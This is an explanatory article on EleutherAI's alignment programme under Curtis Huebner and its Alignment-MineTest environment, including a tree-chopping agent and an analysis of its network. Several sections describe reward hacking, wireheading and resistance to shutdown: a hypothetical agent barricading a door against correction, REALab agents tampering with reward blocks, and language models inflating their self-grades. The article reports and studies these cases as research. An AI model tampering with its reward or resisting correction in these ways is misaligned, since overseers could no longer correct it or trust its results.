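# EleutherAI's early alignment work under Curtis Huebner and the Alignment-MineTest project

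## Curtis Huebner and EleutherAI's alignment programme, 2020 to 2023

Volunteers started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server on Discord, hoping to replicate GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI kept closed. Early in 2023 the group became a non-profit AI research institute run by three people, including Curtis Huebner (known online as AI_WAIFU), who was also its head of alignment. His main project, Alignment-MineTest, aimed to turn Minetest, an open-source engine for block-building games much like Minecraft, into an environment for studying AI agents that can interfere with their own reward or with attempts to correct them.

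Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Huebner's project approached it through reinforcement learning (RL), training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designers' program gives the agent for outcomes they want. The agent's policy is the trained function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent sees to what it does. EleutherAI's other large area of safety work was interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally.

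### From chat server to institute

Alignment began at EleutherAI as a side interest. Many core members thought it important, as EleutherAI recalled in May 2023, but the group existed mainly to support open-source research, and people discussed alignment in a single channel while they worked on other things. That channel later grew into several. Members ran reading groups, including one on a modified version of a curriculum by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo and another on interpretability papers, which invited the papers' authors to present them. In its second retrospective, which covers the period from mid-2021 onward, EleutherAI called the reading groups probably the most notable success of its alignment activity up to early 2022, which suggests that much of that activity was education and conversation. The large engineering effort of those months went into GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter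 language model that the group released in February 2022.

Some of the conversation was real theory, if rough. The retrospective reproduces a chat message in which Huebner tackled a problem in decision theory. In the problem, an agent is unsure which universe M it lives in and picks the policy π with the highest expected utility, the sum over all M of P(M) × U(M(π)), where P(M) is the probability of a universe and U scores how it turns out under the policy. If U has no upper limit, the sum may not converge. For example, if the k-th universe has probability 1/2^k and contains 2^k units of whatever the agent values, each universe adds 1 to the sum, which grows without limit. The usual fix is to cap U, but the agent then becomes indifferent when the amounts at stake are far outside the range in which U varies.

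Huebner proposed rescaling utility separately inside each universe, so that the best policy available there scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the rest fall in between. An agent built this way would pursue enormous quantities of something (catgirls, in his example) where they were possible and small quantities where they were not. He wrote that he had not proved anything about the proposal, and he did not mention one drawback. If one universe can hold at most ten units and an equally probable one can hold a billion, a single unit in the small universe counts for as much as a hundred million in the large one. He also wanted the scheme to cover infinite quantities, for which ordinary division gives no answer. The message is a good example of EleutherAI's alignment work before 2022, which was inventive and done in public but not developed beyond the idea stage.

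Most of the people doing this work then left. Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of the founders, started Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in March 2022. Leo Gao went to OpenAI to continue his alignment research but still joined discussions on EleutherAI's server. Others moved to Stability AI or set up new groups such as CarperAI, which worked on training language models from human preferences. EleutherAI described a vicious cycle in which people left for places with more activity, making the group even less active. For a while, some members wondered whether the group was finished.

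According to the retrospective, EleutherAI had lost so many of its alignment researchers that it was "not in a good position" to do alignment research outside interpretability. Interpretability was an exception because the group still had its language models and the skills to train more, and new contributors were arriving in the second half of 2022 to study those models. Work on agents, or on the theory of what goals an AI system should have, had no comparable material to draw on once the people who cared about it had left.

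Much of this was due to money. Leahy had found that volunteers would not do boring work without pay. Stella Biderman, who had stayed, similarly concluded that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. In a comment on the forum LessWrong about an organisation that paid 30% below industry salaries, Huebner (as AI_WAIFU) argued that anyone who believes the future of humanity is at stake should not economise on hiring and keeping talented people.

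Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning a reorganisation. She guessed that people came to the server because they could watch and join research as it happened, so she first set out to get projects running there again. She opened a channel for her own interpretability project, persuaded other researchers to organise theirs on the server, and helped contributors find funding to do EleutherAI work part-time. Stability AI provided support, and by the end of the year the server was busy again.

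EleutherAI then set up the institute early in 2023. It explained in its announcement that most contributors could not sustain cutting-edge research alongside a forty-hour job, and that more than twenty of them were now doing research full time. Leahy and Black stepped down as leaders. Biderman, Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit would run the new organisation, funded by donations and grants and advised by a board that included Leahy and Colin Raffel of the University of North Carolina.

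EleutherAI stayed open to the public, and Biderman liked to compare it to a research institute where anyone can wander in, listen to a meeting and speak up. A project typically had a public channel, one or more organisers, and whoever was contributing at the time, some of them salaried and others not. Huebner therefore had less control over people's work than the title "head of alignment" might suggest. He could propose a project and look for money and computing power, but a volunteer who lost interest could stop turning up. The announcement did not specify how many of the twenty or so full-time researchers worked on alignment.

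### Rules for choosing projects

*Alignment Research @ EleutherAI* (Huebner, 2023), published on 3 May 2023, set out how the institute meant to work on alignment. Huebner thought the field had no settled paradigm, meaning no agreed account of what the problem is and what would count as progress on it. His example was research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where people cannot check. Someone proposes a strategy, and someone else finds a case where it fails. Sometimes the strategy can be patched, but often the failure turns out to be fundamental and the strategy loses its appeal.

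If that is how the field moves, Huebner reasoned, an organisation would be unwise to bet on one strategy, and more unwise still to adopt a grand plan for solving alignment. It should settle on rules for choosing projects and be ready to change course. EleutherAI listed three:

- Volunteers, partners and collaborators must be enthusiastic about the project.
- The institute must believe that the project will not raise existential risk from AI on balance, and must check this even when the project looks like a large gain for alignment.
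- Either EleutherAI is better equipped for the project than anyone else in the field, or the project is interesting or important and other researchers are neglecting it.

This is a sensible response to the events of 2022. A group that cannot order people to work has to choose work they want to do, so requiring enthusiasm mostly makes an existing constraint explicit. Requiring an advantage or a neglected problem keeps a small institute from producing a weaker copy of a large company's existing work. A group that has promised little can also drop a refuted idea easily.

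The safety check is harder to assess. Huebner gave no procedure for it, and whether a piece of research raises or lowers existential risk on balance is one of the most contested judgements in the field. EleutherAI's own practice of publishing everything was disputed on these grounds. Nora Belrose, one of its interpretability researchers, wrote in the second retrospective that many people concerned with alignment think open models and open results make the world more dangerous, because they speed up AI or put it in the wrong hands, though she strongly disagreed. Two careful people could apply the check to the same release and reach opposite answers, so the rule is a promise to think before starting and settles few disputes.

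The rules also make continuity harder for some projects than for others. They cover whether a project may begin, but not how long to persist with it or which of two acceptable projects should get the next engineer. An interpretability study can use an existing model and produce a result fairly soon. A research environment needs a long stretch of software work before anyone can run the experiment that justified it, and Leahy had found volunteers unwilling to do that sort of work. If projects depend on enthusiasm and readiness to pivot is considered a virtue, a project still under construction is more likely to lose its contributors. Huebner described the problems behind Alignment-MineTest as its "long term goal", which requires some commitment that lasts after contributors' enthusiasm fades.

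A firm five-year plan would probably have meant little for EleutherAI's volunteers, since its founders had just left. As an institute with paid staff, though, EleutherAI could probably have promised one or two people's time to a slow project while keeping its flexible rules for most work.

Huebner's list of broad research directions began with interpretability, which he described as a tractable field that existing machine-learning researchers could enter easily. He acknowledged that most of the institute's recent effort had gone there. The second direction was specifying values in agents that are part of the world they act on, the subject of Alignment-MineTest. The third was ELK, and the fourth was testing in practice the alignment schemes that researchers had so far debated mainly in theory. He wanted people to build such schemes even when they knew the schemes would fail for a sufficiently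 capable system, because some problems appear only in practice.

Another direction concerned Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and raises or lowers that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened. The reassuring theorems about this process usually assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the starting set. Without it, the reasoner can become confident and wrong. For example, suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time. If the coin is actually fair, after enough tosses the reasoner will be almost certain of the 30% hypothesis, because it is closer to the truth than the other. Huebner pointed out that practically every deployed system violates the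 realizability assumption, and that such systems often work anyway. He wanted to know why they work, and how to fix them when they don't.

The last item was verifiable computation, meaning better ways to check and secure what a computer is running, from the hardware up. Huebner hoped this could help put theoretical bounds on what a system can do.

Two smaller activities date from the same period. One was a project on Markov chains and language models, which Huebner discussed on the podcast *The Inside View* in July 2023. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, which makes it one of the simplest kinds of sequence to give a model. The other was a series of alignment talks that EleutherAI began around the start of 2023. The first instalment to appear in writing, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1* (2023), was published on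 23 March. Huebner opened the session, and Steve Byrnes spoke on the challenges of making brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as general as a person's) safe and beneficial. The transcript was produced with a tool made by Conjecture, the founders' new company, so Conjecture and EleutherAI were evidently still on good terms.

### Huebner's view of the risk

Huebner was pessimistic about AI. In the July 2023 interview, he put his own probability of doom (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) at about 90%. His median estimate for the arrival of AGI was around 2028.

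The year before, he had argued in public about how a person should live with odds like these. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of alignment research, wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem and should instead try to "die with dignity". Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubled a minute chance would earn one unit, even if survival remained very unlikely. He wanted to give people a reason to do useful work without having to believe that they would succeed.

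AI_WAIFU replied with an obscenity, then gave his reasons. He wrote that, whatever the odds, making dignity the goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and that he did not think he would fight nearly as hard for it. He also expected the attitude to push other people into useless despair. He planned to think carefully about his next move and get to work.

Huebner did not dispute Yudkowsky's estimate, and he is unlikely to have thought it wildly wrong, given his own 90% figure the following year. They disagreed about motivation, and both had a point. Yudkowsky feared that people who need hope will start planning for a world in which the problem is easier than it really is, while Huebner feared that people without hope will stop planning. The greater danger probably varies from person to person, and neither man offered evidence about anyone but himself and people he imagined to be like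 him.

A more technical comment by AI_WAIFU, on corrigibility, is closer to the research he went on to lead. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its operators correct, update or shut it down. Some researchers hope that it is a "basin of attraction", meaning that a nearly corrigible agent would want to become more corrigible, and small errors in its design would shrink over time. Huebner attributed this effect to the agent's preferences about its own future preferences. But he expected the values of any agent that had such preferences and could act on them to change, and they might settle, cycle or behave chaotically. On that view, a designer cannot assume that an agent given good values will keep them.

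Huebner's timeline left little time for the project he had chosen. If there was an even chance of AGI by about 2028, a research environment begun in 2022 had perhaps six years to be built, produce findings and influence how companies trained their systems. He also conceded in the May 2023 post that nobody had yet seen the failures he worried about in a deployed system. The reason for starting early was that these failures might appear only in more capable agents, when there would be less time to study them.

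## What Alignment-MineTest was meant to study

Textbooks depict reinforcement learning as a loop in which the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In this picture, the agent can't alter itself or the channel that carries its reward. EleutherAI objected in its second retrospective that the agent in a deployed system is one part of the environment, and its reward comes from another part. The failures Huebner worried about all start from this difference.

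### The embedded-agency argument

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to consider whether a move will damage his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same kind of parts. Her situation, embedded agency, raises several puzzles, including how an agent can reason about its own choices when those choices are also facts about the world. Alignment-MineTest was mainly concerned with a more practical problem, that an embedded agent can affect its own reward and its overseers.

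A reward has to come from something, such as a sensor, a computer program or a person pressing a button. If the agent acts in the same world as that source, some sequence of actions may change what the source reports. The same is true of safeguards such as an off switch, a monitor or a team that retrains the agent after a mistake. EleutherAI concluded that the agent will be able to interfere with any mechanism for aligning it or correcting it after deployment. This is slightly too strong, since good engineering can make a mechanism very hard for the agent to reach. But engineers have to build and maintain that separation, which is simply given in the textbook diagram.

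In wireheading, the classic failure of this kind, an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) recounts how rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. People also use the word loosely, but a forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, reserves it for an agent that tampers directly with the signal going into its learning algorithm, and treats fooling a sensor or rewriting the reward function as separate cases. Reward hacking is broader and covers any way of scoring well that the designers did not intend. It does not require an embedded agent, since a program that exploits a scoring bug in a video game is also reward hacking.

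The other half of the problem is corrigibility. EleutherAI admitted on its project page, *Alignment MineTest*, that it had no complete definition of the term and worked from examples such as accepting a shutdown. Corrigibility is difficult because an agent with almost any goal will usually achieve less of that goal if someone switches the agent off or gives it a different goal.

### What an agent gains by interfering

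A hypothetical example shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose an agent in a block world gets 1 point for each tree it cuts down and cuts one every 50 steps, so it scores 20 points in an episode of 1,000 steps. Now add a switch that gives 1 point per step while the agent holds it down. If the agent needs 100 steps to reach the switch, it can hold it for the remaining 900 and score 900 points without cutting any trees. RL training favours whichever policy scores higher, so it would favour holding the switch even if the agent had no malice or concept of cheating.

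The switch also gives the agent an incentive to resist correction. If an operator pulls the agent away at step 300, it ends with 200 points instead of 900, so it would gain by barricading the door first, provided this took fewer than 700 steps. An agent that cuts trees instead of using the switch has a smaller incentive of the same kind, because an interruption at step 300 would leave it with 6 trees instead of 20.

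Distance also matters, because most RL algorithms discount later rewards. If each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value, the switch is still worth more than twenty times as much as the trees. At 10% per step, the trees are worth more because the switch is so far away. An agent with that discount rate would cut trees until one happened to bring it close to the switch.

Africa and Ting proved a more general result for the case where the agent can tamper from any state. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering always gives a reward of 1, and no ordinary action gives more than r on average, where r is below 1. Let γ be the weight on a reward one step away, relative to one now. Tampering forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Taking one ordinary action and then doing as well as possible is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering forever is better by at least 1 − r, which is positive,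 so the best policy tampers at every step.

They then trained two small language models to see whether this happened in practice, using the grade each model gave its own work as its reward. On a summarization task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the grades didn't affect the reward, they were still too generous, but much less so. Wireheading was easy in this setup because a model only had to write down a higher number.

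The tree-cutting agent might never learn to use its switch. A simple RL algorithm adjusts the policy using rewards the agent has received, so if the agent never reaches the switch during training, the 900 points never enter its data. It will keep cutting trees and look safe. A more capable agent that had learned how its world works and could plan ahead might work out what the switch does without touching it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an agent's capability to tamper from its incentive to do so. If an agent behaves well only because it lacks the capability, its behavior is little evidence that a more capable agent would be safe.

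DeepMind researchers had already seen agents behave in these ways. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a 3D world in which an agent collects apples and its reward is stored in the positions of two blocks. Pushing or carrying the blocks changes the reward the agent receives. An agent that learned from ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. Another, which chose each action for its immediate score, gathered apples until one of them brought it next to a block, then picked up the block. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance.

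Some agent designs would leave the switch alone even if they understood it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that predicts each plan's outcome and uses its current utility function to score that outcome. In the tree world, such an agent would foresee that holding the switch leaves the trees standing, and would reject the plan. But someone still has to specify the utility function, and if the agent learns it from people, it may gain by making those people easier to satisfy.

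### The plan of 2022

In 2022, EleutherAI outlined an exploratory phase for the project, with Huebner as the primary contact. Because most alignment research at the time was theoretical, the goal was a rich, easily modified environment where alignment researchers could test their techniques. The GitHub issue *For more people to learn about the EleutherAI/minetest project* (Pantyhose-X, 2023) reproduced the outline and asked the maintainers to add it to the top of the repository's introductory page.

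The outline named three earlier projects as models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of tiny grid-based games, each illustrating a safety problem such as interruptibility or reward gaming. Each game has a performance function that the agent cannot see, so researchers can compare the reward it collects with how well it did what they wanted. BASALT is a Minecraft competition with tasks such as finding a cave, in which, as MineRL explains, human judges replace a preset reward function. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues) used Minecraft to develop general-purpose agents that draw on knowledge from the internet. EleutherAI wanted to study the safety problems from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in a world as rich as those of the other two projects.

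It gave three reasons for wanting this. The first was interpretability. Researchers mostly studied networks that classify images or generate text, where everything relevant is in the input or the output. An agent in a game has to keep track of things it cannot see, such as what is behind a hill, and researchers would eventually need to find such hidden factors inside a real system. The second was that the main alignment techniques assumed a hard boundary between the AI and its task, its environment and the people around it. Minetest could soften that boundary enough to look for failures similar to reward hacking. The third was that none of the existing Minecraft environments for RL ran in real time, which made it hard to study how people and agents interact.

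The outline for this phase promised only preparation for experiments. EleutherAI would produce a report on the Minetest code (which it expected to be mostly links to existing documentation), candidate test set-ups for different alignment problems, designs and roadmaps for a full environment and any further work, and a formal project proposal. It would also build a prototype that could start the game, send it simulated keyboard and mouse input, and return the frames. The work was to take two or three months and finish in December 2022. The candidate set-ups were the most scientifically important part of the plan, because a reward switch or an off switch is only useful if someone has worked out what an agent's response to it would prove.

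EleutherAI later described the order of the planned research on its project page. It would first finish the interface to the game and train some basic agents. Then it would study the agents' internals and run misgeneralization experiments, which test whether an agent has learned a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior in new situations. In the long term, it hoped to demonstrate corrigibility failures in standard RL systems and develop ways to prevent them.

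The last step was realistic, at least on a small scale, because Uesato and colleagues had already demonstrated tampering and a remedy for it in REALab. Their agent takes one action and asks its supervisor about another, chosen independently from the same policy. It learns only from the supervisor's answer. If tampering inflates all answers equally, the tampering action gets no special credit. Agents of this design avoided tampering and still performed the task well. The guarantee doesn't hold when tampering favours some answers over others, as many realistic kinds would.

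### How far a game can soften the boundary

One objection is that Minetest also has a hard boundary. The agent's neural network is a separate program that receives frames and sends key presses, and nothing the agent digs or builds can alter its weights or learning algorithm. If the game world contains a reward switch, a researcher put it there. EleutherAI partly conceded this in the outline, writing that Minetest could not fully test the assumption of a boundary but would get "much closer".

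That claim is fair for the three models the outline named. In gridworlds, a designer usually has to write each opportunity for tampering as a special rule, and neither BASALT nor MineDojo was designed to study tampering. The claim is weaker against REALab, which EleutherAI left out of the outline and which had put the reward inside a physical 3D world two years earlier. Kumar and colleagues described REALab as only partially embedded, because its agents could not modify their own code. Botworld, an older platform, went further by making agents from the same parts as everything else in its world.

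Besides being open to everyone, Minetest had one advantage over REALab. Agents could complete every REALab task without going near the blocks that held their reward, whereas a real assistant has to deal with the people who rate it as part of its job. Kumar and colleagues suggested fixing this with tasks that involve moving the blocks. Minetest players mostly dig up and place blocks, so an agent learning to build could easily stumble on a reward stored in them.

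The experiment would be worth running despite the sceptic's point, because it could compare how different training methods respond to an opportunity to tamper without exposing the agent's own code. Kumar and colleagues considered such a test valid but incomplete. They thought a method's failure in the game should worry anyone who plans to deploy it, but a method that passes could still fail in the real world, which offers many more ways to tamper. The game would have to include an opportunity to tamper, but in July 2023 EleutherAI was still passing rewards to the agent directly from the game's code, and it described studying embedded-agency failures as a long-term goal.

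### Evidence since 2023

In May 2023 EleutherAI knew of no such failures in deployed systems, but researchers have since found many cases of reward hacking in language models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment that contained no answers, and nearly every model searched for them anyway. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early training run, about 43% of the rewarded attempts in one coding environment had exploited material that gave away the solution.

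Most of this is reward hacking without wireheading, since the models sought the answers and did not tamper with the grading. Developers have responded by rebuilding the boundary that the textbook diagram assumes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes grading submitted code in a separate environment, so that changes the model makes to its own workspace do not affect the grader. This works for code but is harder when the feedback comes from people the system talks to all day.

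In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on text versions of the gridworlds that inspired the project, without stating the goal. In a game meant to reward laps of a track, one model stepped back and forth between two squares to collect points. Not knowing the goal explains only part of this sort of result. When the researchers told another model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, but a stronger model had reached 48 without being told. Further RL training of smaller models widened the gap between observed and hidden reward.

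The interruption result shows that behaviour alone can mislead anyone testing for corrigibility. One model scored very well because it did not resist being shut down, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect.

Later researchers tried something close to the planned misgeneralization experiments in Minecraft. They took an agent already trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe and rewarded it for collecting items, hoping it would learn to stay alive to collect more. It collected items well but kept dying of hunger or from dangers at night. They also failed to redirect a similar agent toward making an iron sword, and suspected it was still pursuing a goal from its earlier training. A simpler explanation is that the agents had never learned the necessary skills and rarely discovered them by chance. Neither experiment gave the agent a way to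 tamper with its own reward or resist a shutdown.

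## The Minetester software and the tree-chopping agent

By July 2023, Alignment-MineTest had working software and one trained agent. Huebner, Klassert, Shabalin, Fennell and Hessler described both in a report on EleutherAI's blog. The software, Minetester, lets an RL program play Minetest. The agent had learned to break wood from trees, and much of the report is an attempt to work out how its network did this.

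### Why EleutherAI left Minecraft

Researchers could already train agents in Minecraft, usually through MineRL. EleutherAI's main objection was the number of layers this involved. MineRL runs on Malmo, a Microsoft platform, and Malmo runs on Minecraft. The original Malmo had not been updated for half a decade, and because Minecraft is closed source, modifying it requires decompiling it first. Adding a feature meant reverse engineering a lot of old code. Minetest is smaller, all of its components are open source, and its developers expect people to change it. Users can write scripts called mods that add blocks, change the rules or alter the game's physics.

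EleutherAI also wanted several agents, or agents and people, to share a world, and it thought existing frameworks could not really support this. That was slightly unfair, since MineRL lists MarLÖ as a library specifically for multi-agent work in Minecraft. But MarLÖ also runs on Malmo, so it would not have solved the maintenance problem.

Minetester makes four additions to Minetest. The most important lets a mod set a reward, which Minetester then passes to the agent's program.

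Minetester also synchronizes Minetest's server, which runs the world, with its client, which draws the picture and takes the player's input. Normally neither waits for the other, so a slow agent can miss a good deal. *Craftium* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024), which presents a later RL framework on the same engine, gives the example of monsters attacking the player while the client waits for the agent to act. In Minetester the server and client advance together, so the speed of the agent's computer does not affect what happens in the game. This helps with training but makes it awkward to study people and agents interacting in real time, which was one of the project's original aims. EleutherAI left real-time interaction for later.

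Minetester can also run without a display, which is useful because the machines that train neural networks often have no monitor. One method uses Xvfb, a program that imitates a screen in memory. The other, still unfinished in July 2023, replaces the game's drawing code. This second method was worth finishing because Malagón and colleagues attribute part of the slowness of MineRL and MineDojo to Xvfb.

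The last addition is a wrapper in Python, the language of most machine-learning software. It follows the conventions of OpenAI Gym, then a common interface for RL. The agent's program submits an action and gets back the next frame, the reward and a flag indicating whether the episode has ended.

### Training an agent to break wood

EleutherAI trained its agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used and fairly simple RL algorithm. The agent plays for a while under its current policy. Part of the network, called the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. PPO then calculates each action's advantage A, meaning how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic's estimate. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

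PPO also limits how far the policy can profit from changing in one update. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm adjusts the network to maximise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common choice, and the agent took an action with probability 10% and it turned out well. Once the new probability reaches 12%, raising it further adds nothing to the score. This makes it less likely that one lucky stretch of play will overturn the whole policy.

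The method needs rewards to learn from, and an untrained agent found almost none. Breaking a block takes sustained digging at one spot. If a block needed 20 consecutive steps of digging and the agent pressed the dig button with a 50% chance at each step, it would succeed in about one attempt in a million, even if the camera never moved. EleutherAI reported that its agents flailed, seldom broke anything, and very rarely broke a block that earned a reward. When every reward is zero, the critic learns to predict zero and PPO has nothing to reinforce.

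Other researchers had met the same difficulty. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes some Minecraft tasks as impossible to learn from scratch through RL, and first trains the agent on online videos of people playing. EleutherAI made the task easier instead. It kept the dig button pressed, so the agent was always digging. It cut the remaining choices to a few camera movements and moving left, right or forward, and gave a bonus for jumping. A mod then added rewards for having a tree in view, being near a tree and breaking wood. Rewarding progress toward a goal like this is called reward shaping.

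Reward shaping can cause reward hacking. EleutherAI's example script gives 1 point for each block of wood. If having a tree in view gave 0.01 points per step (an invented figure, since the report gives no sizes for the bonuses), an agent that looked at a tree for 500 steps would score as much as one that broke five blocks. Locking the dig button probably helped, because an agent that stands close to a tree and faces it will then break it even if the policy hasn't learned to dig.

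A single step of the finished system goes as follows:

1. The client draws the scene. The software shrinks the image, removes its colour and combines it with a few earlier frames, so that the network has some information about movement.
2. The network produces a probability for each available action, and the program picks one, such as turning right.
3. The wrapper adds the dig command and sends everything to the game as a player's input.
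4. The server advances the world. If a block breaks, a function in the mod checks whether the block's name contains "tree" and, if so, sets the reward to 1.
5. Minetester returns the reward with the next frame. During training, PPO later uses both to adjust the network.

### Looking inside the network

The network has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out local patterns. After each layer, a ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers feed two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward.

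EleutherAI first studied the network without any pictures from the game. It used an optimizer to adjust the pixels of an image until the image strongly raised one of the network's outputs. Images optimized to raise the critic's value estimate had a repeating small-scale pattern but nothing recognisable. EleutherAI then did the same for the agent's preference for turning left or right. Left turns depended more on something near the middle-left of the picture, and right turns on something closer to the edges. EleutherAI called this "very flimsy evidence", but it suggested that the network might turn toward whichever side looks rougher while moving forward and jumping, since trees look rough.

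The actor and critic weights overlapped more than chance would predict, which indicates that both rely on some of the same visual features. The network was also clearly asymmetrical, although the game world is mostly symmetrical. EleutherAI suspected that noise from training caused the asymmetry but thought some of it might be useful.

Next it took screenshots while playing the game and fed them to the network. When it mirrored a picture, the turning preference reversed. The preference also depended on whether a tree stood on the left or the right, across several kinds of tree and background. This is good evidence that the network responds to what is in the picture and doesn't just habitually turn one way. Mirroring alone can't show that the tree is responsible, because it also moves every hill and shadow to the other side. Comparing pictures with trees on the left and right gives better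 evidence of the tree's role, though each picture still contained other things.

EleutherAI used night scenes to test a simpler explanation, that the network might just turn toward the darker side, since trees are darker than their surroundings by day. At night trees are brighter than the background, and the network still turned toward them. This rules out the simple brightness rule but not one based on contrast or texture, including EleutherAI's own roughness hypothesis, because a tree at night still has plenty of edges. A rough object that isn't a tree, such as a pile of rubble, would have been a better test. EleutherAI mentioned changing the game's textures as another option but reported only the night scenes.

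The hardest part was finding out how the network computed its turns. EleutherAI assumed that individual neurons would each have a meaning, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This is reasonable, but a network can still spread one concept over many neurons. The first layer's neurons were simple detectors for edges, light patches and dark patches. Most neurons in the second layer tracked the brightness of a patch or its inverse. EleutherAI couldn't interpret another large group in that layer, but one neuron there responded fairly consistently to trees. The third layer was similar and also had a "tree detector".

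To check whether the tree-detecting neuron in the third layer affected the agent's choices, EleutherAI calculated a gradient, which measures how much the turning preference would change if the neuron's activity rose very slightly. The gradient was strong and pointed in the expected direction, so the neuron is connected to steering. But a gradient only describes tiny changes. To find out whether the agent needs this neuron, EleutherAI would have had to switch it off and see whether the agent still turned toward trees. If other neurons carry the same information, the agent might steer just as well without it.

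The report also credits the agent with the advanced technique of leaving the bottom log of a tree in place and climbing on it to reach the higher wood. This may be a side effect of the controls rather than a learned technique, and it is hard to tell which without a comparison. A player's eyes in Minetest are more than one block above the ground, so an agent that looks straight ahead while digging will hit the second log first, and the bonus for jumping would help it climb the one below.

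These findings come from a single policy, and another training run could have produced a network that works differently. The researchers chose the screenshots and didn't say how many they tried or how often the network turned the expected way. They also didn't say how much wood the agent usually collected, so the report shows that it could break wood but not how reliably. EleutherAI acknowledged that further investigation brought diminishing returns and that it never fully understood the network.

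### Lessons for interpretability

EleutherAI's researchers had to reconstruct how the software turned a screenshot into the network's input by reading the code of Gym and Minetester, a step they thought the software should automate. They also wanted a way to record players' actions. Their network used JAX, a numerical computing library, and they knew of no JAX equivalent to TransformerLens, a popular interpretability tool for language models.

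Another lesson was that understanding the policy requires understanding the environment. The behavior EleutherAI found in the network amounts to turning toward trees, moving forward and sometimes jumping. Without some knowledge of the game, it would be hard to tell that this collects wood. The locked dig button supports the point more strongly than the report's own argument does, because the command to dig comes from the wrapper. Someone who understood every weight in the network but had never seen the wrapper would conclude that the agent only walks up to trees. EleutherAI expected the task to be much harder if the investigator did not know the training objective or could not watch whole episodes.

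It speculated that model-based agents, which learn to predict how their environment will respond, might be easier to interpret because their networks would represent more of that environment. It did not present this as a complete solution, since no model can represent the whole universe.

EleutherAI's broadest conclusion was that developers should design AI systems for interpretability and alignment from the start, instead of making them as capable as possible and then trying to understand them. The project is consistent with this advice but provides little evidence for it. Small grey images and a handful of actions made the agent easier to analyse, but the researchers could still explain only part of it. To test the advice properly, they would have needed a second agent that did the same job but was built to be interpretable.

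### How much of the plan EleutherAI delivered

The table compares what EleutherAI had planned with the state of the project in July 2023.

| Planned work | State in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Interface between the game and an RL program | Working, with better headless drawing unfinished |
| Basic trained agents | One PPO policy for breaking wood |
| Interpretability of agents | Partial analysis of that policy |
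| Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym | Planned with the Farama Foundation, which maintains it |
| Recorded human play, for agents to imitate | Next step |
| Model-based RL | Planned |
| Several agents in one world | Planned |
| Misgeneralization experiments | None, though the night scenes tested unfamiliar lighting |
| Wireheading and corrigibility tests | Long-term goal |

For a simple wireheading test, training the agent was harder than writing the software. EleutherAI already had a function that rewarded the agent for breaking a tree, and a similar one could have rewarded it for hitting a switch. But the agent had to do a real task well enough to face a meaningful choice.

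Development seems to have continued for a few months after the report. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source code, listed the latest change to EleutherAI's repository of baseline agents as around October 2023 and the latest change to its copy of Minetest as around January 2024. These dates are rough and could miss later work, because the service had not checked either repository since about June 2024. The changes to the Minetest copy could also have been routine updates from the original engine. According to Ecosyste.ms' *minetest-interpretabilty-notebook* page, EleutherAI created the notebook behind the interpretability analysis on 7 July 2023, updated it within the hour, and had not changed it again by March 2025.

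Minetest, now called Luanti, was still under active development in August 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. If EleutherAI's copy stopped changing in early 2024, anyone reviving Minetester would have to catch up with more than two years of engine changes.

### Craftium

Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano released the first version of Craftium in 2024, and Malagón and colleagues presented a much fuller version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. Craftium makes many of the same changes to the engine as Minetester. In both, mods set the rewards, the server can wait for the client, and a Python library connects the game to the agent. Craftium also supports Gymnasium, which Minetester had not yet adopted in July 2023.

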